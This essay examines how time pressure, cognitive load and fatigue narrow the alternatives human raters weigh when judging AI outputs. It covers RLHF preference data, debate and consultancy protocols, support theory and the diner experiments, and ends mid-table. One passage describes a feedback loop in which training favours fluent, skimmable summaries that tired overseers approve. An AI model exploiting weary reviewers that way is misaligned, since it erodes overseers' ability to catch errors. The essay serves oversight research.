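# Time pressure, cognitive load and the alternatives human overseers consider when judging AI outputs

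## What human judges of AI do, and why their working conditions matter

Human oversight of AI largely consists of people reading an AI system's output and judging it. A judge may pick the better of two chatbot answers, mark a claim as true or false, or approve the next step of a system that acts on its own. When a company collects these judgments in bulk as training data, the judge is usually called a rater. Raters work through long queues under time limits, often while thinking about other things. These conditions may lead them to consider fewer alternatives before deciding.

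A rater might have two minutes to choose between two answers of about 400 words each. The user has asked how long savings take to double at 6% interest a year, and has mentioned halfway through the question that the interest stays in the account. The first answer is fluent and well laid out, but it ignores compound interest and divides 100 by 6 to get nearly 17 years. The second is clumsy and includes a digression on tax, but it gives the right figure of about 12 years. At an ordinary pace of 240 words a minute, reading both would take more than three minutes, before any checking. The rater skims, sees nothing wrong with the first answer, and picks it.

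The example is invented, but real raters face similar time limits. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 survey of 160 US data workers by the technology workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, found that 69% had to meet an "average estimated time" for each task. More than half of those workers thought the time was often too short to do the task accurately. One former rater described having five minutes to read, grade and comment on essay-length texts. The two groups recruited respondents through social media and worker networks, so the percentages may not hold for the whole industry. Raters of Google's early chatbot Bard sometimes had as little as three minutes per answer, according to a Bloomberg investigation summarised in Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*.

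With more time, the rater in the example might have considered four possibilities: the first figure is right, the second is right, neither is, or each is right on a different reading of the question. (If the saver withdrew the interest every year and kept it as cash, 17 years would be correct.) The last possibility would prompt the rater to reread the question, where the remark about leaving the interest in the account settles which reading is correct. The *comparison set* is the set of alternatives that a judge actually weighs against an output or claim, and *narrowing* is a reduction in its size or variety. In the example, the set shrank to little more than "this one looks fine". How probable the first answer seems depends on the alternatives it is compared with, and psychologists have expressed this relation as a formula.

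A rater with two minutes can also go wrong without narrowing. They might consider a second reading of the question but miss the sentence that decides it. That would be a failure to take in information, which a better page layout might fix. The wrong verdict looks the same in both cases, which is one reason narrowing is hard to study from verdicts alone.

### How a verdict becomes training data

*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes how OpenAI's contractors worked in September 2026. They read a real user's prompt, summarised what they took the user to want, then rated and critiqued a set of ChatGPT's replies. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review. Cox obtained an internal document that mentions projects with more than ten thousand contractors (*People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, 2026).

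The simplest record of such work is a pairwise preference: a prompt, two answers, and a label for the one the rater preferred. A large collection of these records is *preference data*. Developers use it to train a *reward model*, a program that gives any answer to a prompt a single score, r. The usual method ties scores to choices with the Bradley–Terry model, under which

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

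Equal scores mean a 50% chance that the rater prefers A. If A leads by one point, the chance is 73%, and if it leads by two, 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible. The developers then train the language model itself to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for departing too far from its original behaviour. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In the savings example, the rater's choice makes the model slightly more likely to write polished answers with bad arithmetic.

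Random labeling mistakes tend to cancel out as labels accumulate, but mistakes that lean the same way do not. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) models this by letting the preference probability depend on the rater's state and averaging over the states in the data. Suppose, with made-up figures, that unhurried raters prefer the correct answer 80% of the time and hurried raters only 40%. If three quarters of the labels come from hurried raters, the pooled preference is exactly 50%. The reward model then learns that the two answers are equally good, and collecting more labels under the same conditions will not change that. The paper is mainly concerned with stress and distress, and it presents its account as a hypothesis, without direct evidence from any company's data.

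More basically, raters may have had no preference to record. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that raters often construct a judgement on the spot, especially on questions of value, and that time pressure encourages snap judgements. They accept that the standard picture is reasonable where one answer is clearly better. The savings question should be such a case, because anyone with a calculator can find the right answer, but the judgement still goes wrong if nobody does the sum.

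In their position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) warn of a possible feedback loop. A tired overseer may approve a plan because its rationale is fluent. If developers count that approval as success, training can favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, which make careful review less likely the next time.

### Debate, consultancy and critique

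The rater in the example would have avoided the mistake with a calculator and five more minutes. More time is not enough for much of what AI systems now produce, such as long proofs or large bodies of code, because the judge lacks the skill to check it. *Scalable oversight* refers to methods meant to let people, or weaker AI systems, supervise AI whose work they could not check unaided. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) explains that if developers are to keep using human feedback, it has to stay accurate as AI systems reach and then pass expert level.

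Many of these methods break a hard task into smaller ones. According to *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), current protocols assume that a single person can judge each piece clearly and correctly. The paper warns that experts may still disagree about some pieces. Working conditions are a second reason to doubt the assumption, because a person who is able to judge a piece correctly might not do so if given only two minutes.

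In *debate*, an experimenter gives two AI systems opposing answers to defend. They exchange arguments for a set number of rounds, then a judge reads the transcript and chooses an answer. In some versions, only the debaters can see a source text, and a tool confirms that their quotations from it are genuine. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues, who proposed debate in 2018, hoped that when both sides play as well as possible, each does best by telling the truth convincingly. In the savings example, a debater defending the answer of 12 years would have good reason to quote the user's remark about leaving the interest in.

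*Consultancy* has a single adviser, who argues for one answer. In the usual experiment, the adviser must defend the wrong answer half the time. The judge asks probing questions and gives a final answer after a fixed number of rounds. Researchers use consultancy mainly as a baseline for debate, and Kenton and colleagues intend it to imitate a worst case of RLHF, in which the people giving feedback cannot tell right from wrong. Consultancy is also close to ordinary use. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy.

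A *critique* is a written account of the flaws in an output, given to the judge before the verdict. The critic may be another AI system or the one that wrote the output. A critique of the first savings answer could be a single sentence: "This leaves out interest on interest, though the user keeps the interest in the account." The judge can check that against the question in a few seconds. A critique need not defend a rival answer, so it could show that 17 years is wrong without mentioning 12. Critique and debate are not sharply distinct, though. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) uses a form of debate in which the critic is closer to a verifier than to an advocate.

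### Four working conditions

Four of the judge's working conditions, often grouped under a word like "overload", are worth distinguishing because a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

*Time pressure* is an actual or felt limit on the time available for a judgement. People can feel such a limit even without a countdown. One rater in the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey described being paid for five minutes per video reviewed. The rater could spend longer on a video, but the extra time would be unpaid.

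*Cognitive load* is the demand that a task and its surroundings make on attention and on working memory, the small store of information a person is using at the moment. It can be high even without time pressure. According to Mitchell and colleagues, a person supervising an AI agent has to keep in mind the agent's goals, plan, current state and past actions while judging whether the next step is safe.

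*Divided attention*, which means doing a second task while judging, is one source of cognitive load. A rater in the union survey worked at home while her daughter played and napped. Simplifying the rating guidelines would reduce her cognitive load but wouldn't remove the interruptions.

*Fatigue* is a decline in performance or effort that builds up with time spent on a task. A judge may treat the tenth and two-hundredth items of a shift differently even if they are equally long and hard and have the same time limit. Giving judges more time per item would relieve time pressure but could make fatigue worse, because doubling the minutes per item doubles the shift if the queue stays the same length.

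Time pressure and cognitive load might well produce different errors. A rushed judge may skip an easy check, while a judge with too much in mind may start the check and lose track partway through. An experiment on one condition is therefore weak evidence about the other. The two tend to occur together in real rating work, which makes their effects hard to separate in job records.

Not caring is a separate problem from these four. One contractor told Cox that they paid no attention to the outputs and chose at random, or deliberately picked the worst. Longer time limits and shorter shifts would not obviously fix those labels. Another contractor, who found no joy in the work, used an AI model for "a little boost" and lost the job over it. In a case like that, a label recorded as human judgement may have come from the model.

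### The hidden variable

The working conditions of people who judge AI outputs plausibly affect their verdicts, yet researchers seldom vary these conditions on purpose or report them. Preference datasets usually contain the prompts, the candidate answers and the labels, and often timestamps, but Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that time on task, breaks and workload are usually missing. Published evaluations have similar gaps. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) coded 284 computational linguistics papers by hand and found that only around half included the guidelines for the human judges or justified the qualities they were rating. Papers that omit the judges' guidelines are unlikely to report how long the judges had been working.

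Time pressure may also affect which items get judged at all. More than 60% of respondents to the union survey said they at least occasionally skipped a task or escalated it because they had too little time. If those are mostly the long and difficult tasks, the finished dataset will have few of the items where careful judgement matters most, and no one will be able to tell this from the labels.

Many studies of oversight protocols also miss the effects of working conditions because they use language models in place of human judges, as Kenton and colleagues did. The substitution is cheap and allows very large experiments, but a model does not tire over a shift or get interrupted by a child at home. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* allows for human error by stating its guarantees in terms of two rates, which are how often a check lets a false claim through and how often the person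 carries out the check incorrectly. Working conditions presumably affect the second rate, so a figure measured on rested volunteers may not hold for raters at the end of a shift.

When researchers report that judges do better with debate than with consultancy, the size of the benefit may depend partly on the conditions of the trial. For example, a judge under heavy cognitive load may consider fewer possibilities and settle for the fluent answer. A protocol that supplies the missing possibility could then help a strained judge more than a fresh one.

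The protocol also affects the judge's load, because the judge has to read any assistance it provides. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) includes a baseline called double consultancy, in which two experts each write a five-turn argument and the judge receives both. If every turn ran to 150 words, that would be 1,500 words, or more than six minutes of reading. The rater with two minutes would get through less than a third of it. The one-line critique of the savings answer takes a few seconds to read and may save a long search for the error. A protocol can thus add to the judge's load or reduce it, depending on the length of the help and whether the time limit allows for reading it. A trial that holds judges to two minutes in total could produce the opposite result from one that lets them finish reading first.

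## How load reduces the number of alternatives a judge weighs

The formula that links a probability to the alternatives behind it comes from support theory, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler set out in *Support Theory* (1994). A person asked how likely something is has one possibility in view, such as "this answer is sound". Psychologists call it the *focal hypothesis*. The person compares the strength of the evidence for it, its *support* (s), with the support for its rivals:

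judged probability = s(focal) / (s(focal) + s(alternatives considered)).

Tversky and Koehler did not explain how memory supplies the support. Later researchers took the formula's second term to cover only the alternatives a person has brought to mind. On that reading, the formula describes what happens when a judge considers fewer alternatives.

Suppose "the answer is sound" has a support of 6, and three possible flaws, a wrong method, a misread question and an arithmetic slip, have supports of 3, 2 and 1. (The numbers are invented, and for simplicity an unsound answer has exactly one of the flaws.) A judge who considers all three flaws puts the probability that the answer is sound at 6/12, or 0.50. If the judge doesn't consider the arithmetic slip, the probability rises to 6/11, or 0.55. If they consider only the wrong method, it rises to 6/9, or 0.67. The probability rises because the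 judge considers fewer flaws, even though they have learned nothing new about the answer and have not changed their mind about any particular flaw.

The size of the change depends on which flaws the judge stops considering. A judge who considered only the arithmetic slip would arrive at 0.86, but people tend to keep considering the stronger alternatives.

An experimenter cannot see which alternatives a judge weighs, but weighing fewer should affect the probabilities the judge reports. The effect should appear when the judge estimates the probability of each of the four possibilities separately and considers only the strongest rivals each time.

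| Rivals weighed each time | Sound | Wrong method | Misread question | Arithmetic slip | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 50% | 25% | 17% | 8% | 100% |
| Strongest two | 55% | 27% | 18% | 10% | 110% |
| Strongest one | 67% | 33% | 25% | 14% | 139% |

Only one of the four can be true, so their probabilities should add up to 100%. A higher total is called *subadditivity*, because people judge the whole to be less likely than the sum of its parts. Tversky and Koehler found that it is widespread. For example, a doctor might give "something other than bronchitis" a lower probability than the sum of the doctor's separate figures for asthma, emphysema and everything else.

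Research has found that when people judge only two complementary possibilities, their probabilities add up to 100%. A judge who has forgotten two of three possible flaws can say "67% sound, 33% unsound" and still look consistent. Approve-or-reject verdicts therefore cannot show subadditivity, in which the probabilities add up to more than 100%, and experiments on it need at least three possibilities.

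### The HyGene model

Support theory does not explain how people come up with the alternatives they consider. Thomas, Dougherty and colleagues (2008), in *Diagnostic hypothesis generation and human judgment*, proposed a model of that process called HyGene. They had in mind people such as clinicians, who think up diseases to explain symptoms, and auditors, who look for the source of an accounting error. Someone wondering what might be wrong with an AI system's answer is doing a similar job. The model has six steps, illustrated here with the savings question from the previous section.

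1. The material in front of the person activates memories of similar cases. These might be earlier answers about interest, together with what turned out to be wrong with them.
2. The memories that pass a threshold combine into a single cue.
3. The cue activates hypotheses in the person's general knowledge, such as "this uses simple interest", according to how well they match.
4. The person draws hypotheses from that pool, the more active ones more often. A hypothesis enters a small set of leading contenders if it is more active than the weakest member. Working memory caps the size of the set. Each draw that turns up nothing new counts as a failure, and the search stops when the failures exceed a fixed number, which the model calls TMAX.
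5. The person compares the memory strength of the focal hypothesis with that of all the contenders, much as in the support formula.
6. The contenders guide what the person looks for next.

In step 4, a judge can lose an alternative because the search stops before it comes up or because working memory has no room for it. Time pressure corresponds most naturally to a lower TMAX, and cognitive load to a smaller cap. If the model is right, extra time would help when the search stops too early but might do little when working memory is full.

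TMAX can also represent effort or motivation, so the model does not distinguish a hurried rater from an indifferent one. An auditor could not tell from a low number of alternatives which one produced a label.

Because of step 6, losing an alternative does more harm than the formula alone implies. A rater who never thinks of simple interest gives the first savings answer too high a probability and also has no particular reason to use the calculator.

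Sprenger, Dougherty and colleagues (2011), in *Implications of Cognitive Load for Hypothesis Generation and Probability Judgment*, simulated a person judging eight possibilities, whose working memory could hold either four hypotheses or two. The smaller capacity raised the total of the eight probabilities only modestly. They kept TMAX, the number of failed retrievals allowed before the search for hypotheses stops, at 10 throughout, so the simulation does not show what time pressure alone would do.

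### Time limits and working memory

The main evidence on time limits comes from *Probability judgment and subadditivity* (Dougherty and Hunter, 2003). In the first experiment, people learned material in the laboratory and then judged probabilities. Those with less working memory capacity were more subadditive, even after the researchers controlled for short-term memory capacity. Subadditivity was also greater when all the viable alternatives were weak. In the second experiment, which used judgements about populations, people with less working memory capacity were again more subadditive, and time constraints increased subadditivity.

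Dougherty and Hunter explain the effect of a time limit by assuming that it cuts short the search for alternatives, so that people recall fewer of them. They report a change in the probabilities people give under time constraints. Their model predicts this change, but a hurried person might give inflated probabilities for other reasons.

Some independent evidence supports the link with capacity. In *The cognitive underpinnings of option generation in everyday life decision-making*, a study of 157 people published in *Cognitive Science*, participants thought up possible actions for everyday situations. Working memory capacity, processing speed and two measures of fluency all helped predict how they did. But differences between people are weak evidence about how load affects any one person. People with a large working memory also tend to do better on maths tests, and they may simply know that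 probabilities should add up to 100%.

Sprenger and colleagues tried to rule out the explanation that people with high capacity gave lower probabilities only because they knew more mathematics. They varied the load on each person, arguing that if the explanation were right, a distraction should not change their judgements.

### The diner experiments

Participants in these experiments imagined waiting on tables at a country diner with four regular customers. Each customer ordered from his own menu of eight dishes, such as the breakfast menu for Bob and the lunch menu for Steve. Participants watched the orders over 50 simulated days, during which each customer ordered two dishes ten times each, two eight times, two four times and two three times. They then judged how likely a customer was to order a given dish. To judge "Bob orders pancakes" by the formula, they would have to remember what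 else Bob ate.

The first experiment had 167 participants. Before each judgement they saw one, four, six or eight letters, which they had to remember until they answered. Each person judged one full menu at each number of letters, so the eight probabilities for a menu should have added up to 100%.

| Letters to remember | Letters recalled | Sum of the eight probabilities | Ranking accuracy (gamma) |
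|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 261.8% | 0.31 |
| 4 | 96% | 265.4% | 0.32 |
| 6 | 84% | 264.7% | 0.23 |
| 8 | 67% | 271.5% | 0.28 |

The sum was far too high even when participants had only one letter to remember. The average dish had a true probability of 12.5%, but participants estimated about 33%. Part of the excess may come from the answer keys, which allowed only multiples of ten. Someone who knew every frequency exactly and rounded to the nearest key would have reached a total of 120%. But the keys were the same at every load, so they do not explain the increase from one letter to eight.

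That increase was 9.7 percentage points, or 1.2 points per dish. Sprenger and colleagues describe it as about 10%, but it is just under 4% of 261.8. It was statistically significant in an analysis that adjusted for working memory and performance on a word puzzle. The puzzle score did not predict the sums by itself, but Sprenger and colleagues kept it in the analysis because it was masking part of the effect of working memory. A reader may reasonably trust the result a little less because it depends on that choice.

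The manipulation may also have been weaker than it looks. When given eight letters to remember, people recalled 67%, or between five and six, compared with about five when given six. Some participants seem to have coped with the heaviest load by giving up on some of the letters, which would have reduced its effect on their judgements. A rater with a chat window open can similarly reduce the distraction by ignoring the chat.

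The second experiment used a more demanding distraction. While giving their probabilities aloud, the 73 participants heard tones of four pitches and had half a second to press the matching key for each. The tones always rose in the same order in the easy version and came in random order in the hard one. The probabilities summed to 177.1% in the easy version and 192.0% in the hard version. They should have summed to 88%, because the totals leave out the two rarest dishes on each menu, which the researchers had used for another purpose. The totals are therefore not comparable with those of the first experiment. The increase was about 2.5 points per dish, twice what the letters produced in the first experiment.

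Both experiments compared heavy load with light load, and neither had a condition with no load. The lightest conditions were one letter and a predictable run of tones. A comparison with no load might show a larger difference.

The rare dishes were also meant to remind people of an alternative. Just before each judgement in the second experiment, participants completed a word with missing letters. The word was either a rare dish from the menu they were about to judge or a dish from a different diner. If people neglect alternatives, a reminder of a real one might have lowered their probabilities, but it made no significant difference to the sums. Under heavy load, people ranked the dishes less accurately after a relevant reminder than after an irrelevant one, which surprised the researchers. The experiment was small and the reminders were of weak alternatives, so it provides little evidence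 about the effect of a well-chosen critique. It does suggest that people don't always weigh an alternative when it is mentioned.

### Higher probabilities, much the same ranking

The last column of the first experiment's table gives gamma, which measures how well the probabilities people gave ranked the dishes. A gamma of 1 means the order is perfect, and 0 means it is no better than chance. Gamma rose and fell across the four loads, but the effect of load was not significant. Load did not significantly worsen the ranking overall in the second experiment either.

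On this evidence, load threatens approvals and confidence ratings more clearly than it threatens pairwise preferences. Suppose a reviewer approves any answer that seems more than 60% likely to be sound. In the worked example, the reviewer rejects the answer when considering two or three possible flaws and approves it when considering only one. A rater choosing between two answers would still pick the same one if load made both look better by a similar amount.

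I would not rely heavily on this contrast, because ranking accuracy was only about 0.3 to begin with. It had limited room to fall, and a modest drop could have escaped notice. Load may also reduce the alternatives a rater considers more for one answer than for the other. In the savings example, the rater is more likely to think about what could be wrong with the clumsy second answer than with the fluent first one. A rater who considers three possible flaws in one answer and none in the other can easily rank them in the wrong order.

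### Distraction while learning

In the third experiment, 101 students did the distracting tapping task earlier, while they learned the customers' orders. Later, with their full attention, they recalled as many dishes as they could from two of the four menus and then judged the probabilities. Those who had learned with random tones recalled fewer dishes and gave higher probabilities.

The number of dishes recalled seemed to explain the difference. The more dishes people recalled from a menu, the lower their total, with correlations of −0.47 for menus where most dishes were about equally common and −0.33 for menus with a few clear favourites. Once the researchers adjusted for recall, the effect of the distraction disappeared. This is the closest the three experiments come to observing a comparison set, because participants listed the alternatives they could produce.

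The result is harder to interpret because recall from a menu was about as closely related to people's totals for *other* menus as to their total for that one. For menus without clear favourites, recall had a correlation of −0.47 with the total for the recalled menu and −0.48 with the total for the menu people had not recalled. So a person's recall may mainly show how well they had learned everything. Good learning could lower the probabilities by bringing more alternatives to mind or by giving people a better sense of how often each dish came up.

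The result also contradicted HyGene. The model correctly predicts that people who learn badly recall fewer alternatives, but it also predicts that they will give *lower* probabilities, because good learning strengthens the focal hypothesis more than it strengthens the rivals. The students who learned badly gave higher probabilities, which fits the simpler idea that fewer alternatives mean higher probabilities. Sprenger and colleagues report that fixing the model has proved difficult.

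In a rating project, the closest parallel is probably training. A rater who half-listened to the session on common errors might remember fewer of them months later, even in a quiet room with plenty of time.

### Was it really narrowing?

In the first experiment, Sprenger and colleagues tried to detect the alternatives indirectly. After each judgement, participants filled in the missing letters of a word. If judging pancakes had brought another breakfast dish to mind, its name should have been easier to complete. Participants completed about as many words from the relevant menu under high load (eight letters to remember) as under low load (one letter), and their scores were almost unrelated to the probabilities they gave.

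That could mean load did not remove any alternatives, but the measure was poor. Participants did the puzzle after repeating the letters back, when the load was over. An alternative might also leave enough of a trace to help with a puzzle even if it was never part of the comparison. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell whether distraction stopped people from retrieving alternatives or from using the ones they had retrieved.

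Research on memory is divided on the first possibility. Sprenger and colleagues cite work from the 1990s by Fergus Craik and others, who found that distraction greatly reduces recall when it occurs during learning but makes little difference when it occurs during recall itself. Other researchers have found substantial interference during recall too. Schelble, Therriault and Miller (2011), in *Classifying retrieval strategies as a function of working memory*, asked people to name animals. People with high working memory capacity did better under normal conditions, but their advantage disappeared under cognitive load. This suggests that load interferes with whatever makes some people good at searching their memory, although naming animals is a very different task from finding flaws in an argument.

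There is also an explanation that involves no narrowing at all. Suppose people estimate how often Bob orders pancakes by going through the breakfasts they remember, and that they get each one wrong with probability d, taking pancakes for something else or something else for pancakes. A dish with a true probability of p then receives, on average,

p(1 − d) + (1 − p)d.

If the true probabilities of the eight dishes add up to 1, the judged probabilities add up to 1 + 6d, where d is the error rate. The total of 261.8% in the first experiment corresponds to an error rate of 27.0%, and the total of 271.5% to one of 28.6%. If holding eight letters in mind made people's memories less reliable by those 1.6 percentage points, that would explain the whole effect without anyone considering fewer alternatives. Poor learning would also increase the error rate, so this account fits the third experiment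 too.

Narrowing and noisier memory are hard to tell apart in the diner because no dish made up more than 41% of a customer's orders. Random error pulls every estimate towards 50%, so it raises the low ones, just as narrowing does. Above 50%, the two should have opposite effects. If an AI system's answers are right 80% of the time, noisier memory should make a judge under load less confident in them, whereas narrowing should make the judge more confident. This matters in practice because pointing out a flaw the judge hasn't considered should help if the judge has narrowed, but would help much less if the judge's memory has become noisier.

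A better way to observe which alternatives people consider would also help. *Using the memory activation capture (MAC) procedure to investigate the temporal dynamics* describes one that uses eye movements. During a task, the experimenter briefly shows an array of items and records which ones the person looks at first, on the principle that people's eyes go to what they already have in mind. In two experiments, the procedure detected the hypothesis that people had retrieved. Using it under heavy and light load might show whether load reduces the number of alternatives people have in mind at the moment of judgement.

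### A rival model

Michael Dougherty is an author of HyGene and of both sets of experiments described above, so a test from another group is valuable. *Where do hypotheses come from?* (Dasgupta, Schulz and Gershman, 2017) argues that models based on memory don't explain how people think of explanations they have never met before, or how they handle problems with far too many possibilities to have stored. It suggests that the mind explores the possibilities one step at a time. At each step, a person considers moving from the current hypothesis to another. They always move if the new one is more probable, and otherwise move with a chance equal to the ratio of its probability to the current one's. The judged probability of a hypothesis is the share of steps spent on it.

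The shares approach the correct probabilities with enough steps, but depend heavily on the starting point when there are few. In the worked example, suppose the judge starts at "the answer is sound" and considers one of the three flaws at random at each step. The chance of moving is 3/6 for the wrong method, 2/6 for the misread question and 1/6 for the arithmetic slip, an average of one in three. A judge with time for only two steps has a 44% chance of never leaving "sound", in which case no flaw enters the comparison. That chance falls below 2% with ten steps.

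In the sampling model, the more convincing an answer seems at first, the less the judge explores alternatives. HyGene lacks this tendency because the plausibility of the current hypothesis does not affect its search for the next one. The sampling model fits the danger of fluent AI answers fairly well, though Dasgupta and colleagues did not study people judging AI.

Dasgupta and colleagues ran experiments with a guessing game. A friend looking at a scene names one object in it, such as a table, and the participant estimates the probability that the scene also contains, say, an object beginning with C. Some participants got the question in that form, while others read "a chair, a computer, a curtain or any other object starting with a C", which means the same thing. Typical examples like these raised the estimates, as support theory predicts. Unlikely examples, such as a cannon, a cow and a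 canoe, lowered them. Dasgupta and colleagues call the second effect *superadditivity* and point out that HyGene cannot explain it and that accounts based on random error do not fully explain it. In their sampling model, a person who starts at "cannon" soon moves on to more probable objects, many of which don't begin with C, so the estimate falls.

If time pressure and load reduce the number of steps, typical examples should raise estimates more and unlikely examples should lower them more. Dasgupta and colleagues tested time pressure by cutting the limit from 20 seconds to 5 and paying people to answer quickly. Within that experiment, typical examples raised estimates more on fast answers than on slow ones, but unlikely examples did not lower them significantly more. In another experiment, participants held three digits in mind while they answered. Unlikely examples had a larger effect than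 in the original experiment, but typical examples did not.

The model's best fit used 230 steps for the first two experiments, which had no added load or extra time pressure, 170 for the experiment with the short time limit and 110 for the experiment with the digits. The theory predicts this order. But Dasgupta and colleagues also let the model adjust the number of hidden objects that people imagined in the scene, which fell from six to three to two, so the fits cannot show that the number of steps alone explains the differences between experiments. Load and the short limit were also tested in separate experiments with different participants, and the fast answers were ones that people chose to give quickly. Dasgupta and colleagues describe their predictions about time pressure and load as partly confirmed and ask for more experiments.

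The sampling model predicts that naming a far-fetched flaw can make a judge less inclined to think that the answer has any flaw, whereas HyGene predicts that naming a possible flaw never has this effect. The experiment with the digits suggests that the effect may be stronger in a person who already has something else in mind.

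## Which alternatives are lost first

HyGene predicts that a judge who stops searching early will mostly miss weak alternatives, because strong ones tend to come to mind first. Research on how people think about possibilities suggests that moral wrongness also affects which alternatives come to mind. If so, a hurried judge might overlook a dishonest explanation even when it is fairly likely.

Someone whose car breaks down on the way to the airport will almost immediately think of a few sensible options out of countless possible ones. *By default, people treat immoral actions as impossible* (Phillips, 2017) argues that people start from a small default set of actions that are likely to work and worth doing, rather than listing every option and removing the bad ones. This set mostly leaves out improbable, irrational and immoral events, which people add only on reflection. *How we know what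 not to think* (Phillips, Morris and Cushman, 2019), a review of research across the cognitive sciences, suggests that the default set exists mainly to help people decide what to do. For that purpose, seriously considering an option like hijacking another car would usually waste the traveller's time.

### Hurried judgements of what is possible

Phillips and Cushman (2017), in *Morality Constrains the Default Representation of What Is Possible*, tested the idea with short stories about people facing a problem and 144 things those people might do. In a blog post about the study, Phillips (2017) gives the example of Josh, who is on his way to catch a flight when his car breaks down near a busy intersection. Participants had to say whether it was possible or impossible for Josh to do things like these:

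| Action | Type |
|---|---|
| Hail a taxi at the intersection | Ordinary |
| Fix his car by banging on it | Improbable |
| Sell his car for a ride to the airport | Irrational |
| Sneak onto public transportation | Immoral |
| Teleport himself to the airport | Physically impossible |

Half the participants had 1.5 seconds to judge each action. The other half had to wait at least that long, then could take as much time as they liked. In the Harvard Gazette's *Me, steal?*, Phillips said that people with time to reflect called a quarter of the immoral actions impossible, while hurried people called as many as half impossible. In his own summary, he wrote that hurried people judged almost 40% of immoral and irrational actions impossible, and that people who reflected "rarely" did so. The two hurried figures are compatible because the effect was smaller for irrational actions, but "rarely" understates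 a rate of one in four.

Pure guessing would also produce a rise from a quarter to a half. But guessing should have affected the ordinary actions too. To raise "impossible" answers about immoral actions from 25% to just 40%, hurried people would have to guess 60% of the time. If 95% of people who reflect say that Josh could hail a taxi, guessing at that rate would cut the figure to 68%. Phillips found no real difference for ordinary actions. Guessing could still explain part of the effect if people guess more on immoral actions, perhaps because these take longer to think through.

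In a second study, Phillips and Cushman asked what a person "could", "might" or "may" do. When people had to hurry, their answers to all three questions moved closer to their answers about what the person *ought* to do. In the third study, they looked at judgements that depend on possibility without mentioning it, such as whether someone was forced to act as they did. These judgements matched hurried answers about what was possible more closely than answers given with time to think. This matters for oversight because people judging AI outputs are seldom asked directly what is possible.

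Watkins and Brandt (2019), in *The moral landscape of war*, repeated the test as a registered report, meaning that a journal reviewed their plan before they collected data. They found the effect again, and it varied with how immoral the action was. They also set the stories in a war, where killing a combatant is permissible but killing a civilian is not. This did not affect people's answers in the way Watkins and Brandt had expected.

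### Five questions with nearly the same answer

Phillips's group then asked whether the default also affects moral judgments. *Moral judgments reflect default representations of possibility* used 12 stories with 20 actions each, divided equally among the same five types. In one story, Emily is about to serve a cake she baked for her son's class when she realises it contains nuts, to which one child is allergic. She could serve ice cream instead (ordinary), discover a nut-free cake in the house (improbable), postpone the party for a month (irrational), lie that the cake is nut-free (immoral) or zap the nuts from the cake (impossible).

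The study had 584 participants, each of whom answered one question about every action. Depending on the participant, the question was whether the action was morally acceptable, whether it would be okay, whether people would approve of it, whether it should be allowed, or whether the person in the story should do it. Some participants had 1,550 milliseconds to answer about each action, and the rest were told to reflect. Not everyone in the second group reflected, so the researchers counted any answer given within 1,550 milliseconds as fast.

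They then calculated the share of people who said yes to each question about each action, and checked whether the questions ranked the actions similarly. For the 48 immoral actions, the average correlation between two questions was 0.83 when people answered fast and 0.23 when they answered slowly. A correlation of 0.83 means that the answers to one question account for about 69% of the variation in the answers to another, compared with only about 5% for a correlation of 0.23.

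The questions differ in meaning, since a white lie may be acceptable without being something a person should tell. People with time to think made such distinctions, while hurried people seem to have answered much the same question whichever one they were shown. On average, hurried people found the immoral actions as permissible as people with more time did (p = 0.818).

Noise may explain some of the drop from 0.83 to 0.23. After exclusions, each question had on average about 60 participants in the fast condition and 42 in the slow one, and quick answers from the slow group were then counted as fast. The slow averages are therefore noisier, which lowers correlations. But noise should weaken all ten pairs of questions about equally, and the pairs that diverged most on reflection were those furthest apart in meaning, such as whether an action is acceptable and whether someone should do it. Random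 answering under time pressure can't explain the result either, because it would have lowered the fast correlations.

Another 192 people judged, either fast or slowly, whether the same actions were possible. Those who answered fast were again more likely to call immoral and irrational actions impossible. Their judgements had correlations of 0.68 to 0.80 with the fast moral verdicts, and 0.53 to 0.71 with the slow ones. Part of this could arise because everyone treats teleporting differently from taking a taxi, so the researchers also looked within each type of action. There, fast judgements of possibility correlated significantly with fast moral verdicts in 21 of 25 comparisons, and with slow moral verdicts in 11.

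Time pressure also made people less willing to permit actions that were improbable, irrational or physically impossible. The result for improbable actions is the most striking, because there is nothing wrong with finding a nut-free cake in the house. A hurried person who says that Emily shouldn't do it has probably judged whether it could happen rather than whether it would be acceptable.

### Studies in which verdicts did not change

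Most experiments on hurried moral judgement were designed to test a theory associated with the psychologist Joshua Greene. According to the theory, people reject harming one person to save several because of a quick emotional reaction, while slower reasoning leads them to count the lives saved. If the theory is right, time pressure and cognitive load should make people less willing to sacrifice one person for the others.

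In *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues (2016) put four such dilemmas to 1,102 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States. In the switch dilemma, the only way to save five workmen from a runaway trolley is to divert it towards one. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way is to push a large stranger into the trolley's path. The others involve diverting poisonous fumes in a hospital and throwing an injured person out of an overloaded lifeboat. Half the participants had to answer within 35 seconds, and the rest had to wait 35 seconds before answering. A separate experiment tested the effect of cognitive load on 311 Swedish students. Some watched a seven-minute video while trying to ignore the words on the screen, and others held seven-digit numbers in mind as they answered.

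The table shows the percentage who thought it right to sacrifice the one person.

| Dilemma | Time limit | Forced delay | Load | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 66% | 59% | 67% | 72% |
| Footbridge | 25% | 15% | 9% | 11% |
| Fumes | 59% | 55% | 69% | 80% |
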